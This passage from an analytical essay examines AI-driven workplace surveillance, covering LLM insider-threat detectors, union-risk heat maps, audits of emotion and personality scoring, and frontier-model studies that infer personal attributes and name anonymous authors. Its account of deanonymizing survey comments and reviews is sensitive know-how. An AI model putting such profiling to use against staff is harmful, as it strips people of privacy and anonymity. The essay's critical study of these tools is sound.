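Recent studies have replaced older detectors with language models, but most still use invented offenders. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026), one model rated short stretches of activity on 17 risks, such as USB use and after-hours work, and a second model decided which stretches were malicious. The best combination beat an earlier language-model system's F1 score by 11.4 percentage points on a version of CERT with 2,000 employees, 99 of them offenders.

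However, Alghamdi and colleagues tested the system only on the offenders' logs, not on those of the 1,901 innocent employees. About 46% of the 9,571 stretches of activity in the test were malicious, and they acknowledge that their precision figures don't reflect how rare malicious activity is in the full data. They also used the dataset's documentation to choose the 17 risks, so the models were given a rough guide to the kinds of offence in the data.

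When offenders are rare, even a very good detector can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. If 5 of 10,000 employees are offenders, a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity will catch 4 or 5 of them and wrongly flag about 100 of their colleagues. If the software reassesses everyone each day, it may produce many more false alarms over a year.

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, examined what such a detector's scores mean. The detector is a language model trained on written summaries of innocent employees' days, and a day's score is how badly the model predicts that day's summary. A high score can mean that the employee behaved differently from usual that day, or that the employee belongs to a group unlike the people in the training data. The score alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

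Besides activity, the summaries contained profile information, such as the employee's place in the organisation and simulated personality. When the score covered the whole summary, an offender's incident days scored higher than the same person's normal days 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it covered only the activity, the figure rose to 85%. The usual test barely measures how well a model distinguishes between one person's days, because 99.5% of its comparisons are between days of different people. The profile still affected the score when only activity was counted. When Angdembay attached another person's profile to a day, the trained model predicted the same activity less well. So two employees who do the same things can receive different scores because their profiles differ.

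Newer simulations include the chat messages that CERT lacks. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten language models on 51 simulated days at a company with three problem employees. Jordan carelessly leaves passwords in code, Tasha is disgruntled and writes passive-aggressive messages, and Jax steals data while keeping his messages neutral. Some models had perfect F1 scores for their final verdicts, but models with equally accurate verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised at the first stage. In a scenario where an attacker tricks an employee by telephone and logs in to her account, the weaker models detected the attack but misjudged the victim's role.

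The simulation shows that stronger models can combine clues from several days and sources, which is part of an investigator's job. It can't show that disgruntled employees write passive-aggressive messages, or that those who do are dangerous, because Flynt decided how Tasha would write. The test is more circular in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection (2025)*, where language models wrote the logs, 1% of which represented threats, and language models then looked for the threats. The models that wrote the logs and those that searched them may share the same stereotypes.

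Results also vary between simulations. Flynt cites a test in which existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer simulated dataset. According to Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025), ChimeraLog's 15 types of attack are based on real cases, and experts rated ChimeraLog far more realistic than CERT. The lower score suggests that CERT is too easy, and detection may be harder still in real companies.

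Two examples come from real workplaces, but neither tests predictions of intent. In *RedChronos*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a system in use at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, where they used 10,000 real security alerts. They report that it reduced the number of logs staff had to review by about 90%, but discarding 90% of the logs at random would save as much work. Judging the system requires knowing how many real offenders it caught and missed, and the paper gives such detection rates only for CERT.

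OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT with access to employees' emails and Slack messages to trace leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The model compares a published article with internal documents and suggests who had access to the information. It looks for the source of a leak that has already happened, and it is unclear whether it has identified anyone. None of these projects tested a language model's predictions against confirmed cases of real insiders.

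### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even an employer with good records may be unable to judge a forecast after acting on it, because the action can change who resigns. Suppose software flags 100 employees, of whom 40 would resign if nobody intervened. If managers offer raises and half of the 40 stay, only 20 resign, and the software seems half as accurate as it was. If managers instead expect the flagged employees to leave and stop giving them good projects, perhaps 60 will resign, and the software will seem more accurate than it was.

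Retraining the software on these records makes the problem worse. If flagged employees stayed because they got raises, the model would learn that people like them usually stay, and it might stop flagging them. If they left because they lost good projects, the model would learn to flag more people like them, and managers would have even more reason to give up on those employees.

An employer can avoid this by hiding a random half of the flags from managers for six months and counting how many of the employees in that half resign. Comparing the two halves would also show whether the managers' response reduced resignations. Srivastava and colleagues largely avoided the problem by calculating their scores from archived emails. An employer who suspects theft can't responsibly ignore a serious warning for an experiment, but could run the software on old logs from a period for which investigators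 have since established who stole what.

### Predicting union organising

Some employers try to forecast where workers will organise. Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts* reports, citing Business Insider, that the chain rated each of its 510 stores on more than two dozen metrics, including employee "loyalty", staff turnover, racial diversity and calls to a human-resources tipline. Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon is deploying AI to spy on its workers and bust unions*, describes a more ambitious system called Atlas, which came to light in a legal dispute with the Canadian union Unifor. The article, which is openly hostile to Amazon, says Atlas combines "hundreds of data points" to measure unrest at each worksite and predict future organising.

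Both systems rate workplaces, so at most they identify groups with a higher risk. A store's racial diversity is not evidence of what any worker has done or plans to do. A manager who sees a high rating may still start looking for the supposed organisers.

Whole Foods would have found it very hard to check its map against successful union votes. When workers at a Philadelphia store voted to unionise, WHYY's *Center City Whole Foods workers vote in favor of unionizing* described the store as on track to become the chain's first unionised US location. One success among some 500 stores is far too few to measure a forecast's accuracy. Attempts to organise are probably more common and would make a better test, but management may never hear of those that workers abandon early.

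Employers can also influence the outcome. British Columbia's labour board found that Amazon had increased hiring at a warehouse in Delta "in order to thwart the union's certification application", and later rejected the company's bid to overturn the ruling, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Amazon’s bid to overturn B.C. labour ruling on workers’ unionization rejected*. Extra staff can dilute a union's support. If 110 of 200 workers back the union, adding 50 who don't reduces its support from 55% to 44%. The reported findings don't show that a forecast prompted the hiring. But if an employer responded to a forecast in this way and the union failed, a correct forecast would look like a false alarm in the records.

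Workers may also stop calling the tipline if they learn that calls raise their store's risk rating. The stores with the worst problems could then appear to have the lowest risk, and the employer would lose warnings about safety or harassment.

The Daily Beast's *Whole Foods Tracks Stores at Risk of Unionizing With a Heat Map* quotes Whole Foods as saying of the map that early identification lets the company direct resources to the "highest need locations". Those resources could be better pay and repairs, or consultants who campaign against unions. A more accurate theft detector spares more innocent people, but workers who organise are not offenders, and a more accurate forecast of organising may just help the employer interfere sooner. Whether a legal ban on inferring emotions also covers such predictions is a separate question.

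### When a flag only starts an inquiry

Defenders of these systems reply that a flag is only a reason to investigate. Angdembay cites incident-response guidance from CERT that separates detecting something unusual from the inquiry that confirms or refutes it, and stresses confidentiality and documented procedures. On this view, the 100 false alarms in the earlier example are acceptable. The test narrows a search from 10,000 people to about 105, and a flagged person has about a 1 in 23 chance of being an offender, compared with 1 in 2,000 for the whole group. If an analyst can clear most of the 105 by checking whether a download was part of their job, and those people never hear about it, the harm is small and the company may prevent a serious theft.

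This is a good argument for flags based on specific actions, such as copying thousands of files to a private account, because an analyst can check whether the employee had permission. It is much weaker for flags based on tone or declining "fit", because the analyst has no record to check for secret disloyalty. The inquiry may then consist of watching the employee more closely until she does something that looks suspicious.

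The defence also depends on what happens after a flag. Employers could publish how many inquiries the software triggered, how many confirmed an offence and how long the others took. They could also have analysts investigate flagged employees alongside a random sample of unflagged ones, without knowing which were which. This would show whether the software does better than chance and whether a flag biases the inquiry, though if offences are rare, several companies would have to pool their results. Employers could also compare the later pay, promotions and departures of cleared employees with those of similar colleagues who were never flagged.

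They would also have to show that the inquiry comes first. The system that Li and colleagues describe can revoke an employee's access to the company network, for threats it rates as more serious, before passing the case to a human. This may be sensible when someone appears to be copying files at that moment, but it would lock out an innocent employee before anybody had looked at the evidence.

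## Audits of products and studies of monitored workers

Outsiders testing a commercial product usually have no reference standard, because nobody can look up an applicant's true personality or an agent's true mood. A simpler test that doesn't need one is to submit the same person twice, change only something irrelevant, such as the wall behind them, and compare the scores. If the scores differ, at least one is wrong, but matching scores show little, since a program that gave everybody the same score would also pass.

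### Glasses and bookshelves

Journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk used this method in 2021 to test a Munich start-up's software for scoring recorded job interviews. The company said its AI analysed applicants' voice, language, gestures and facial expressions to produce a personality profile. *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) explains that the team made several hundred clips. In some, an actress answered interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. For the others, video producers digitally altered recordings of a varied group of people. Each comparison changed only one factor.

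The start-up was Retorio, according to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*. Its software scores the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The actress scored lower on conscientiousness with glasses and much lower on neuroticism with a headscarf. An Asian test subject scored much higher on conscientiousness and much lower on neuroticism with a bookshelf or art behind him than with a plain background. Darkening a Black woman's video lowered her agreeableness score and raised her neuroticism score. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the company said that voices counted towards the scores.

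Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. That is true of human interviewers. In *Virtual first impressions*, Cook, Thompson and Ross found that people on video calls seemed more trustworthy and competent in front of plants or books. Retorio says it derives a profile from the behaviour a person displays, and it compares this profile with observers' ratings instead of self-reports. The software may therefore predict quite well how an interviewer would judge an applicant sitting in front of a bookshelf. But companies sell such tools as a way to make hiring more objective and less dependent on a recruiter's taste, and software that reproduces a recruiter's reaction to a bookshelf does neither.

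The test shows that the scores depended on things other than personality. It doesn't show that glasses lower everyone's score, because the costume changes involved a single actress. Applicants can see the same effect in the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, a demonstration whose scores change with the lighting, glasses or an image filter.

### One applicant, several personalities

*Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports a more systematic audit of two products, Crystal and Humantic AI, which estimate applicants' personalities from their résumés or LinkedIn pages. Personality is not emotion, but like software that infers mood from emails, these products draw conclusions about a person from text written for another purpose. Both give scores for DiSC, a commercial scheme with four traits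 (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness). The DiSC website advises against using the scores to screen job applicants.

Most of the 94 volunteers supplied both a résumé and a LinkedIn page. The researchers scored the same people under two conditions at a time and correlated the two sets of scores. They required a correlation of at least 0.90, a textbook minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals. The table gives the range of correlations across traits.

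| What differed between the two scores | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the same résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | Above 0.98 |
| A LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn page | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Same résumé a month later | Identical | Above 0.96 |
| LinkedIn page seven to ten months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal's scores from résumés and LinkedIn pages had their lowest correlation, 0.23, for dominance. By the rule of thumb used earlier, if an applicant's résumé put her in the upper half for dominance, her LinkedIn page had about a 57% chance of doing the same. Both products let employers rank applicants even if some scores come from résumés and others from LinkedIn.

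Crystal's median score for each trait hardly changed from one run to the next, but individual applicants moved up and down the ranking. An employer who looked only at the medians would not have noticed these shifts.

When a résumé contained a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI apparently ignored the résumé and scored the LinkedIn page, which would explain its results for added links. The system also stored the connection between that page and any email address in the résumé, so the researchers could submit a page containing only that email address and get the same personality profile back. In one case, it connected a participant's LinkedIn page to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference. A résumé could also affect the score of the linked LinkedIn page, which changed after the researchers submitted a résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

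Some of the differences in the table have legitimate causes. People update their LinkedIn pages, so their scores could reasonably change over nine months. The researchers also scored the résumés with added links about four months after the versions without them. But Humantic AI's scores for unchanged résumés were very stable over one month, so the delay is unlikely to explain correlations as low as 0.08. Agreement between résumés and LinkedIn pages is probably even lower than the table shows, because two-thirds of the résumés contained a LinkedIn link. For the 27 that did not, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30.

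Humantic AI advertised an accuracy of 80% to 100%, and Crystal 80%, based partly on users' ratings. Neither explained its figure in enough detail for anyone to check it. As with the emotional-support app described earlier, users' approval is poor evidence of accuracy, especially because personality descriptions are often vague enough to suit many people.

Tools that analyse voices have failed similar tests. Rhea and colleagues cite an automated phone interview that gave high scores for competence in English to a candidate who was speaking German or Chinese. Newer tools built on language models can also be unreliable, as the Polish call-centre study showed.

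### Different scores for different groups

An irrelevant influence does more harm if it consistently affects the same people. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) tested two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on 400 official portraits of American professional basketball players. She explained in *The Conversation* that she chose these portraits because the players are similar in age, gender, clothing and fitness, and all look at the camera.

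On average, Face++ rated Black players' faces twice as angry as white players' faces, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, nearly the same smile scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. But it rated Collison's expression 27% angry and Hayward's 0.13% angry.

When Rhue compared players with similar smiles, Face++ rated Black players angrier however much they smiled. With Microsoft's service, the difference appeared when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened. Nobody asked the players how they felt, and the comparison depends on the accuracy of the software's smile scores. Still, there is no obvious reason why Black players would have been so much angrier than other players with the same smile when they were photographed. The simplest explanation is that the services learned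 from labels or images that reflected people's prejudices.

When an employer acts only on extreme scores, a modest difference in two groups' average scores can lead to a large difference in how often their members are flagged. Suppose two groups of employees are equally angry, but the software scores one group half a standard deviation higher. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that flags 5% of the lower-scoring group will flag about 13% of the higher-scoring group.

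The bias can involve gender as well as race. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2023) describes an experiment by Muralidhar and colleagues in which software assessed mock job interviews and often rated men substantially higher than women on qualities such as enthusiasm, competence and motivation. Muralidhar and colleagues suspected that the people who supplied the training scores had relied on gender stereotypes. If so, a benchmark that used the same raters would not reveal the bias.

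### Why HireVue and Microsoft withdrew their tools

HireVue, an American company that records and scores job interviews, used to analyse applicants' faces. According to EPIC's *Consumer Cases*, the company said facial expressions determined 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 that the assessments were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces, and EPIC (2021) reported that the company acknowledged the public outcry. Maurer (2021) dates the change to March 2020.

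HireVue's main stated reason for dropping facial analysis was that it added little. In the company's announcement, *Industry leadership*, Zuloaga (2021) wrote that in most jobs visual analysis correlated with performance far less than other elements did. He added that software for analysing language had improved so much that non-verbal data no longer added significant predictive power. According to Kahn's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), non-verbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. HireVue's chief executive said this wasn't worth the concerns about bias.

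If facial expressions accounted for at least a tenth of the score under the old system but improved its predictions by 0.25%, they could decide which of two applicants with equally good answers ranked higher while barely helping to predict who would do the job better. Both figures may be right, because lively faces and lively answers often go together, and expressions would then have repeated some of the information in the words. Either way, employers had little to gain from the analysis of facial expressions, which attracted more criticism than any other part of the product.

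HireVue published an audit at the same time, which it had commissioned from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm. The firm examined one ready-made assessment for people early in their careers and concluded that it worked as advertised "with regard to fairness and bias issues". Kahn reports that the auditors recommended that HireVue investigate how the system treated different accents. They also found that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", which the software had trouble scoring and passed to human reviewers. A fairness audit is not evidence of validity, because an assessment can treat groups equally and still predict poorly who will do well.

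Independence can also limit auditors' access to a product. When Humantic AI discovered the audit by Rhea and colleagues and offered to collaborate, the researchers declined to avoid a conflict of interest, giving up possible access to the model and its data. HireVue's auditors spoke to the company's data scientists and customers, but they were working for HireVue.

Fortune (2021) reported that HireVue's assessments still considered speech and word choice, which leaves the question about accents open. According to The Decoder, the American Civil Liberties Union later alleged that HireVue and its client Intuit denied a promotion to a deaf employee, whose rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims.

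In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face API would no longer infer emotional states or attributes such as gender and age. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. The company said its work with internal and external researchers had raised questions about privacy, the lack of agreement on what "emotions" are, and whether the link between expression and feeling holds across uses, regions and groups of people. It was also concerned that customers could use the results to stereotype people or deny them services. It kept the capability for some accessibility tools, such as its app Seeing AI.

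The Face API is one of the two services that Rhue tested, though Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention her study. Microsoft does report there that, in its work with customers on matching faces, poor image quality caused some errors that at first looked like unfairness, and that poor images can be more common in some groups. This could be relevant to the darkened video in the Bavarian test. An applicant with a cheap camera in a dim room may get a worse score even if the software doesn't respond to her race at all.

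Microsoft's withdrawal covered only faces. The Decoder lists Microsoft's Azure cloud service among those that offer sentiment analysis of companies' internal messages. Doubts about how to define emotions apply to messages as much as to faces.

### What workers expect and what monitoring does

Corvite and colleagues surveyed 395 American adults about hypothetical uses of emotion AI at work. Andalibi, one of the researchers, reports in Interactions that a third saw no benefit to themselves as employees. Even those who saw some benefit had serious concerns about privacy, autonomy, their wellbeing and the power the software would give employers. Respondents also expected to perform worse, because trying to get favourable readings from the system would make them anxious and distract them.

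Many of these concerns involve emotional labour, which means managing one's feelings, or at least how one shows them, to meet the demands of a job. Flight attendants and shop assistants have long had to do this for customers. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 American workers, who regarded emotion AI as a deep violation of privacy. Some might fake emotions for the software to keep their real ones private.

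Fourteen job seekers who had been interviewed with emotion AI described similar problems, according to Interactions. Some worried that a system would expect women to smile more, or that the employer would sell or leak the results. Others disliked having to display emotions in ways that felt unnatural. The only thing they appreciated was being able to record their answers at home whenever they liked, which doesn't require AI.

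These studies are good evidence of what can go wrong, because interviewees can explain why something bothers them. They are weaker evidence of how often it does, because the survey respondents were imagining the software, and people often adapt to things they dread or fail to foresee what will bother them most.

Research on actual monitoring covers many more people but seldom concerns emotions. In a meta-analysis of 94 samples totalling 23,461 people, the psychologist Daniel Ravid and colleagues studied electronic performance monitoring, which includes any technology that records how people do their jobs. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and they found that it increased stress whatever form it took. Workers viewed monitoring more favourably when it was more transparent and less invasive.

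Ravid's near-zero average could combine jobs in which monitoring helps with jobs in which it does harm. Still, the result puts the burden of proof on the employer. A vendor can't assume that measuring workers more closely makes them more productive, and emotion AI is a particularly invasive kind of measurement.

Monitoring can fail by rewarding the wrong activity. According to The Decoder, a 2022 New York Times investigation found that social workers at the insurer UnitedHealth received lower ratings for keyboard inactivity while they were talking to patients. These workers can improve their ratings by typing more and talking less, although the conversations are a large part of their job.

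ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) describes Lannie Duong, a clinic pharmacist whose employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked why she took so long. Many of her patients had chronic diseases, and she often needed interpreters. She says the pressure left her feeling "not trusted, not appreciated", and that she lost her job after taking medical leave. This is one person's account of her employer, but it illustrates how timing calls and appointments can penalise a worker whose patients need longer ones.

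### Burger King, California and Meta

Burger King announced in early 2026 that it would introduce Patty, an AI chatbot in employees' headsets. According to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), Patty tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you" and tells staff when a soda fountain is running low. The Decoder describes Patty as evaluating how friendly employees are.

Counting polite words and scoring friendliness need different evidence. Anyone can check a count of polite words by listening to a few hundred orders, ideally from noisy restaurants and people with a variety of accents. To check a friendliness score, the company would have to ask customers how friendly the cashier was, because a cashier can say "thank you" rudely or be friendly without using any of those words. If Burger King only wants to count the words, Patty could do that well without inferring anyone's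 feelings.

*Bossware Comes to California*, which a coalition of research and labour organisations published in October 2026, covers a much wider range of tools. Lansing's *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (2026) reports that the coalition names dozens of monitoring platforms and draws on the experiences of 25 workers in fields such as healthcare, warehousing, software, cleaning and hospitality. Some describe employers who fired workers and left them nobody to appeal to. Lansing concludes that such software is widespread across industries.

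Twenty-five accounts can show that a practice exists and how it affects the people who describe it. If a practice affected 10% of workers, a random sample of 25 would have a 93% chance of including at least one of them. But 25 accounts can't show how common a practice is. Even if the coalition had chosen the workers at random, a finding that half of them had experienced a practice would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Labour organisations are also probably more likely to hear from workers with complaints.

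Workers may also have no way of noticing that software is tracking their emotions, because it can attempt this from just a recorded call or a chat message. Víctor Sánchez, who directs one of the organisations in the coalition, told Lansing that secretive tracking of emotional states was among the scariest things they learned about, but he assumed that it required facial recognition and eye scanning.

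In 2026, twenty-six employees alleged that Meta scored their productivity using keystrokes, screen content, messages and emails, then used those scores to choose whom to lay off. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) reports that a federal judge declined to halt the layoffs but said the case raised "serious questions". That decision does not establish whether the allegations are true, and it does not amount to approval of how Meta selected people.

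To prove their central claim, the employees would need evidence that the scores existed and influenced the selection. Whether the scores measured productivity is a separate question, and the earlier studies of activity logs give reasons to doubt that they did.

Layoffs also make such a score hard to check afterwards. A company that dismisses everyone with a low score never finds out how well those people would have worked, so it can compare scores with later performance only among the people it kept. It could instead test the score before using it, for example against ratings by colleagues who haven't seen it. No such test of the alleged Meta scores is publicly known.

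### The case for employee listening

Some vendors want to distinguish their products from this kind of monitoring. Benjamin Granger is chief workplace psychologist at Qualtrics, which sells software for surveying staff and customers. He told Human Resources Director that monitoring is often secret and has negative consequences for individuals, whereas companies that "listen" are open about what they collect, combine people's comments and punish nobody. His example of listening is a company that holds a quarterly webinar and tells staff that it will analyse the chat for common themes.

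There is a reasonable case for using language models to summarize what workers write. Few people enjoy surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. A large company may also receive more comments than anyone can read. A language model could find that 200 people in different offices are complaining about the same expenses system, and a manager could then fix it without knowing who complained. Such a summary is easier to verify than an emotion score, because a reader can check whether a sample of the comments is about expenses.

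Granger goes further and says that language models can reveal how strongly people feel about an issue and what they intend. He also says that behavioural data, surveys and comments together predict performance and departures much better than any one source alone. This may be true, but he has products to sell, and the article doesn't cite a test. The earlier evidence suggests more modest expectations, particularly for the strength of feelings, which Claude estimated poorly in the support app.

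His distinction also describes how an employer uses a tool, not what the tool can do. Software that summarises a webinar chat could usually score each participant as well, and future managers might want it to. Staff would need safeguards beyond a promise, such as a minimum group size, deletion of individual comments and a written rule against using them in decisions about pay or dismissal. Wilneida Negrón of the workers' organisation Coworker told ABC News that many employers use surveillance tools openly and let employee boards review them.

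An employer that keeps its promises may still not control what the vendor does. The same article describes an investigation by three American universities that found some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. A manager who sees only team averages might honestly tell staff that the data are anonymous while the vendor passes on their names.

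Granger advises employers to show that they act on ordinary surveys before they start analysing conversations. This is sensible for the sake of trust, and also because a company that has been ignoring its surveys probably doesn't need to collect the same complaints again.

### Performing for the score

Workers who know that software is scoring them have a reason to change the behavior it measures. Ellen Cushing of The Atlantic, quoted in The Decoder, imagines having to add to her job "the work of making the emotion robot think that I'm sufficiently cheerful". Acting cheerful for the software burdens workers and makes the scores less accurate.

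The size of the effect depends on how people perform. If everyone adds the same amount of cheer, every score rises equally and the ranking stays the same. But unhappy workers have more to hide. Suppose that

score = (1 − m) × feeling + error

where m is the share of their ups and downs that workers conceal. If nobody conceals anything and the errors are large enough, the score might correlate with feelings at 0.5, which is better than most of the field results described earlier. If workers conceal half, the correlation falls to 0.28, and if they conceal four-fifths, it falls to 0.11. The share of workers in the correct half drops from 67% to 59% and then to 54%, close to a coin toss. The software hasn't changed at all, so a test that the vendor ran on volunteers before the launch would still show 0.5.

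A different error occurs when some workers hide their feelings more than others. If two employees are equally miserable, the one on a temporary contract has more reason to sound cheerful than the one with a secure job. The software will then identify only the secure employee as unhappy. An employer who uses it to offer support may miss the people who most need it.

Performing may also take more effort for some groups. Smith Brain Trust (2022) quotes Rhue on research suggesting that African American workers often have to exaggerate positive emotions to seem as positive as others, for example a sales associate who has to be "over the top friendly". Her audit suggests that workers could have to do the same when software scores their emotions. A Black player could avoid the higher contempt score from Microsoft's old service by smiling broadly, but even a broad smile would not have removed the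 difference in Face++'s anger scores.

When a job requires workers to appear friendly, the employer may want them to perform for the score. A cashier who says "thank you" only because her headset counts it has still thanked the customer. The problem is treating the count as evidence of her attitude or wellbeing, because the headset gives her a reason to say the words whatever she feels.

Keeping the software secret would make staff perform for it less, but only until somebody found out, and it would destroy the trust that honest survey answers also depend on. Removing the penalties is a better solution. People have little reason to disguise a complaint in a webinar chat if nobody will hold it against them, so Granger's conditions could improve the data as well as protect staff. Those conditions also limit what the employer can do with the results. Once a company uses the scores to set bonuses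 or choose people for dismissal, staff have a reason to perform again, and the company would have to repeat its accuracy tests with those consequences in place.

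## Experiments on profiling and persuasion by frontier models

Employers could use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to find out things that staff have not chosen to tell them, and to influence staff. Surveillance can harm an employee as soon as her employer learns or believes something about her, whereas manipulation works only if she changes what she does. Researchers have mostly tested profiling and manipulation separately, and they have much better evidence that models can profile people than that profiles make models better at manipulating them.

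### Facts about the writer

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, such as age, income and place of birth. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three guesses. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). The clues were often small. For example, GPT-4 inferred that one user lived in Melbourne from a comment about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there.

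The researchers did not ask the Reddit users for the correct answers, so they used their own labels. They could see which forum each comment came from and look things up online. Even so, they were reasonably certain of only 1,066 attributes, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible (eight for each of 520 people). The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader when the comments contained clues. It would be right less often about people who reveal little.

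GPT-4 differed from the researchers more in speed and cost than in skill. Labelling took the researchers about 112 hours. They estimate that a model does the work 240 times faster, which would take GPT-4 about half an hour, and at one-hundredth of the cost.

Removing names and places from the text gave only partial protection. After a commercial tool deleted every place it detected, GPT-4 still identified the location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%. An employer that removes such details from staff comments before analysing them may not have made the comments anonymous.

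There is less evidence about the kinds of text people produce at work. *SPARC* (2026) notes that the earlier datasets all consist of written social-media posts, so they can't show how much a model could infer from a call transcript.

Models can also fall back on stereotypes. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 made 94% of the matches correctly, but Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 and the older GPT-4o did no better than guessing, while reporting an average confidence of 73% to 88%. When the models estimated ages without a list of options, even Claude Fable 5 got the 17-year-old's age roughly right in only 26% of attempts. Three unusual texts can't show how common such errors are, but an employee who writes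 unlike others of her age or background risks being misjudged in this way whenever a model reads her messages.

### Personality and mental health

Traits are harder to infer than facts, because people rarely state them. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three models on interviews with 555 American adults about recent events in their lives. For the five main personality traits, the models' scores never correlated above 0.25 with people's own questionnaire answers. The highest correlation for a single question was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", which employers might be tempted to use. When the researchers repeated the scoring with a similar model, its trait scores were very consistent, so they were reliable but not valid.

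Newer results are better. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used seven commercial models to score personality from people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as ratings by friends and family usually do, or better, and averaging several models' scores gave the closest agreement. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* adds that the study covered just over 160 people and did not compare the models' scores with ratings by the participants' own friends and family, or check whether accuracy differed by age, gender or race.

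*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports an average correlation of 0.42 between models' ratings and people's own reports of psychological symptoms. The ratings also tracked day-to-day changes. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a correlation of 0.42 puts about 64% of people in the correct half. A model with that accuracy would be a poor judge of one employee's mental health, but people close to the participants would probably not do much better. Their ratings typically correlate with self-reports at 0.43 to 0.45.

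Several things could explain why Zhu and colleagues found so much less. They used smaller models and an imprecise questionnaire with only two questions per trait. The kind of text also matters. Diaries and assessment interviews invite people to reveal themselves, unlike an email about an invoice. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which correlations reached about 0.45 when a chatbot conducted the conversation as an assessment, and were lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant.

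An employer who just pastes text into a chatbot may also be using a weak method. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, a study of personality tests for organisations, found that large models not trained for the task performed worst, and that agreement with self-reports improved with customisation.

### Naming the author

Staff surveys often promise anonymity, and recent models have made that promise harder to keep. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested models on 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time from a single review, without web access or a list of candidates. On recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time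 when it reported at least 25% confidence.

This ability poses little risk to most employees, because it depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 named fewer than 2% of the authors it had said it did not know at all. But an employer has a list of possible authors and years of their emails, both of which the researchers deliberately withheld. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested how much a short list helps. Given only a paper's title and abstract, a model picked the author from five researchers in the same field 42% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Human judges scored 11%, which is too far below chance to be a good benchmark.

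A model can also search for clues outside the text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names and direct links. An AI agent with web access then identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. These users had openly linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide.

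The same team tested its agent on 33 interviews in which scientists described how they use AI in their work. Anthropic had published the transcripts after partly redacting them. By the researchers' own judgement, the agent correctly identified nine of the scientists and made two other identifications that seemed to be wrong. An exit interview with the name removed contains much the same material, such as projects, job history and complaints about tools. Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator could find most of what their agent found, but few employers would have paid one to look into every anonymous comment.

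### What changes when reading is cheap

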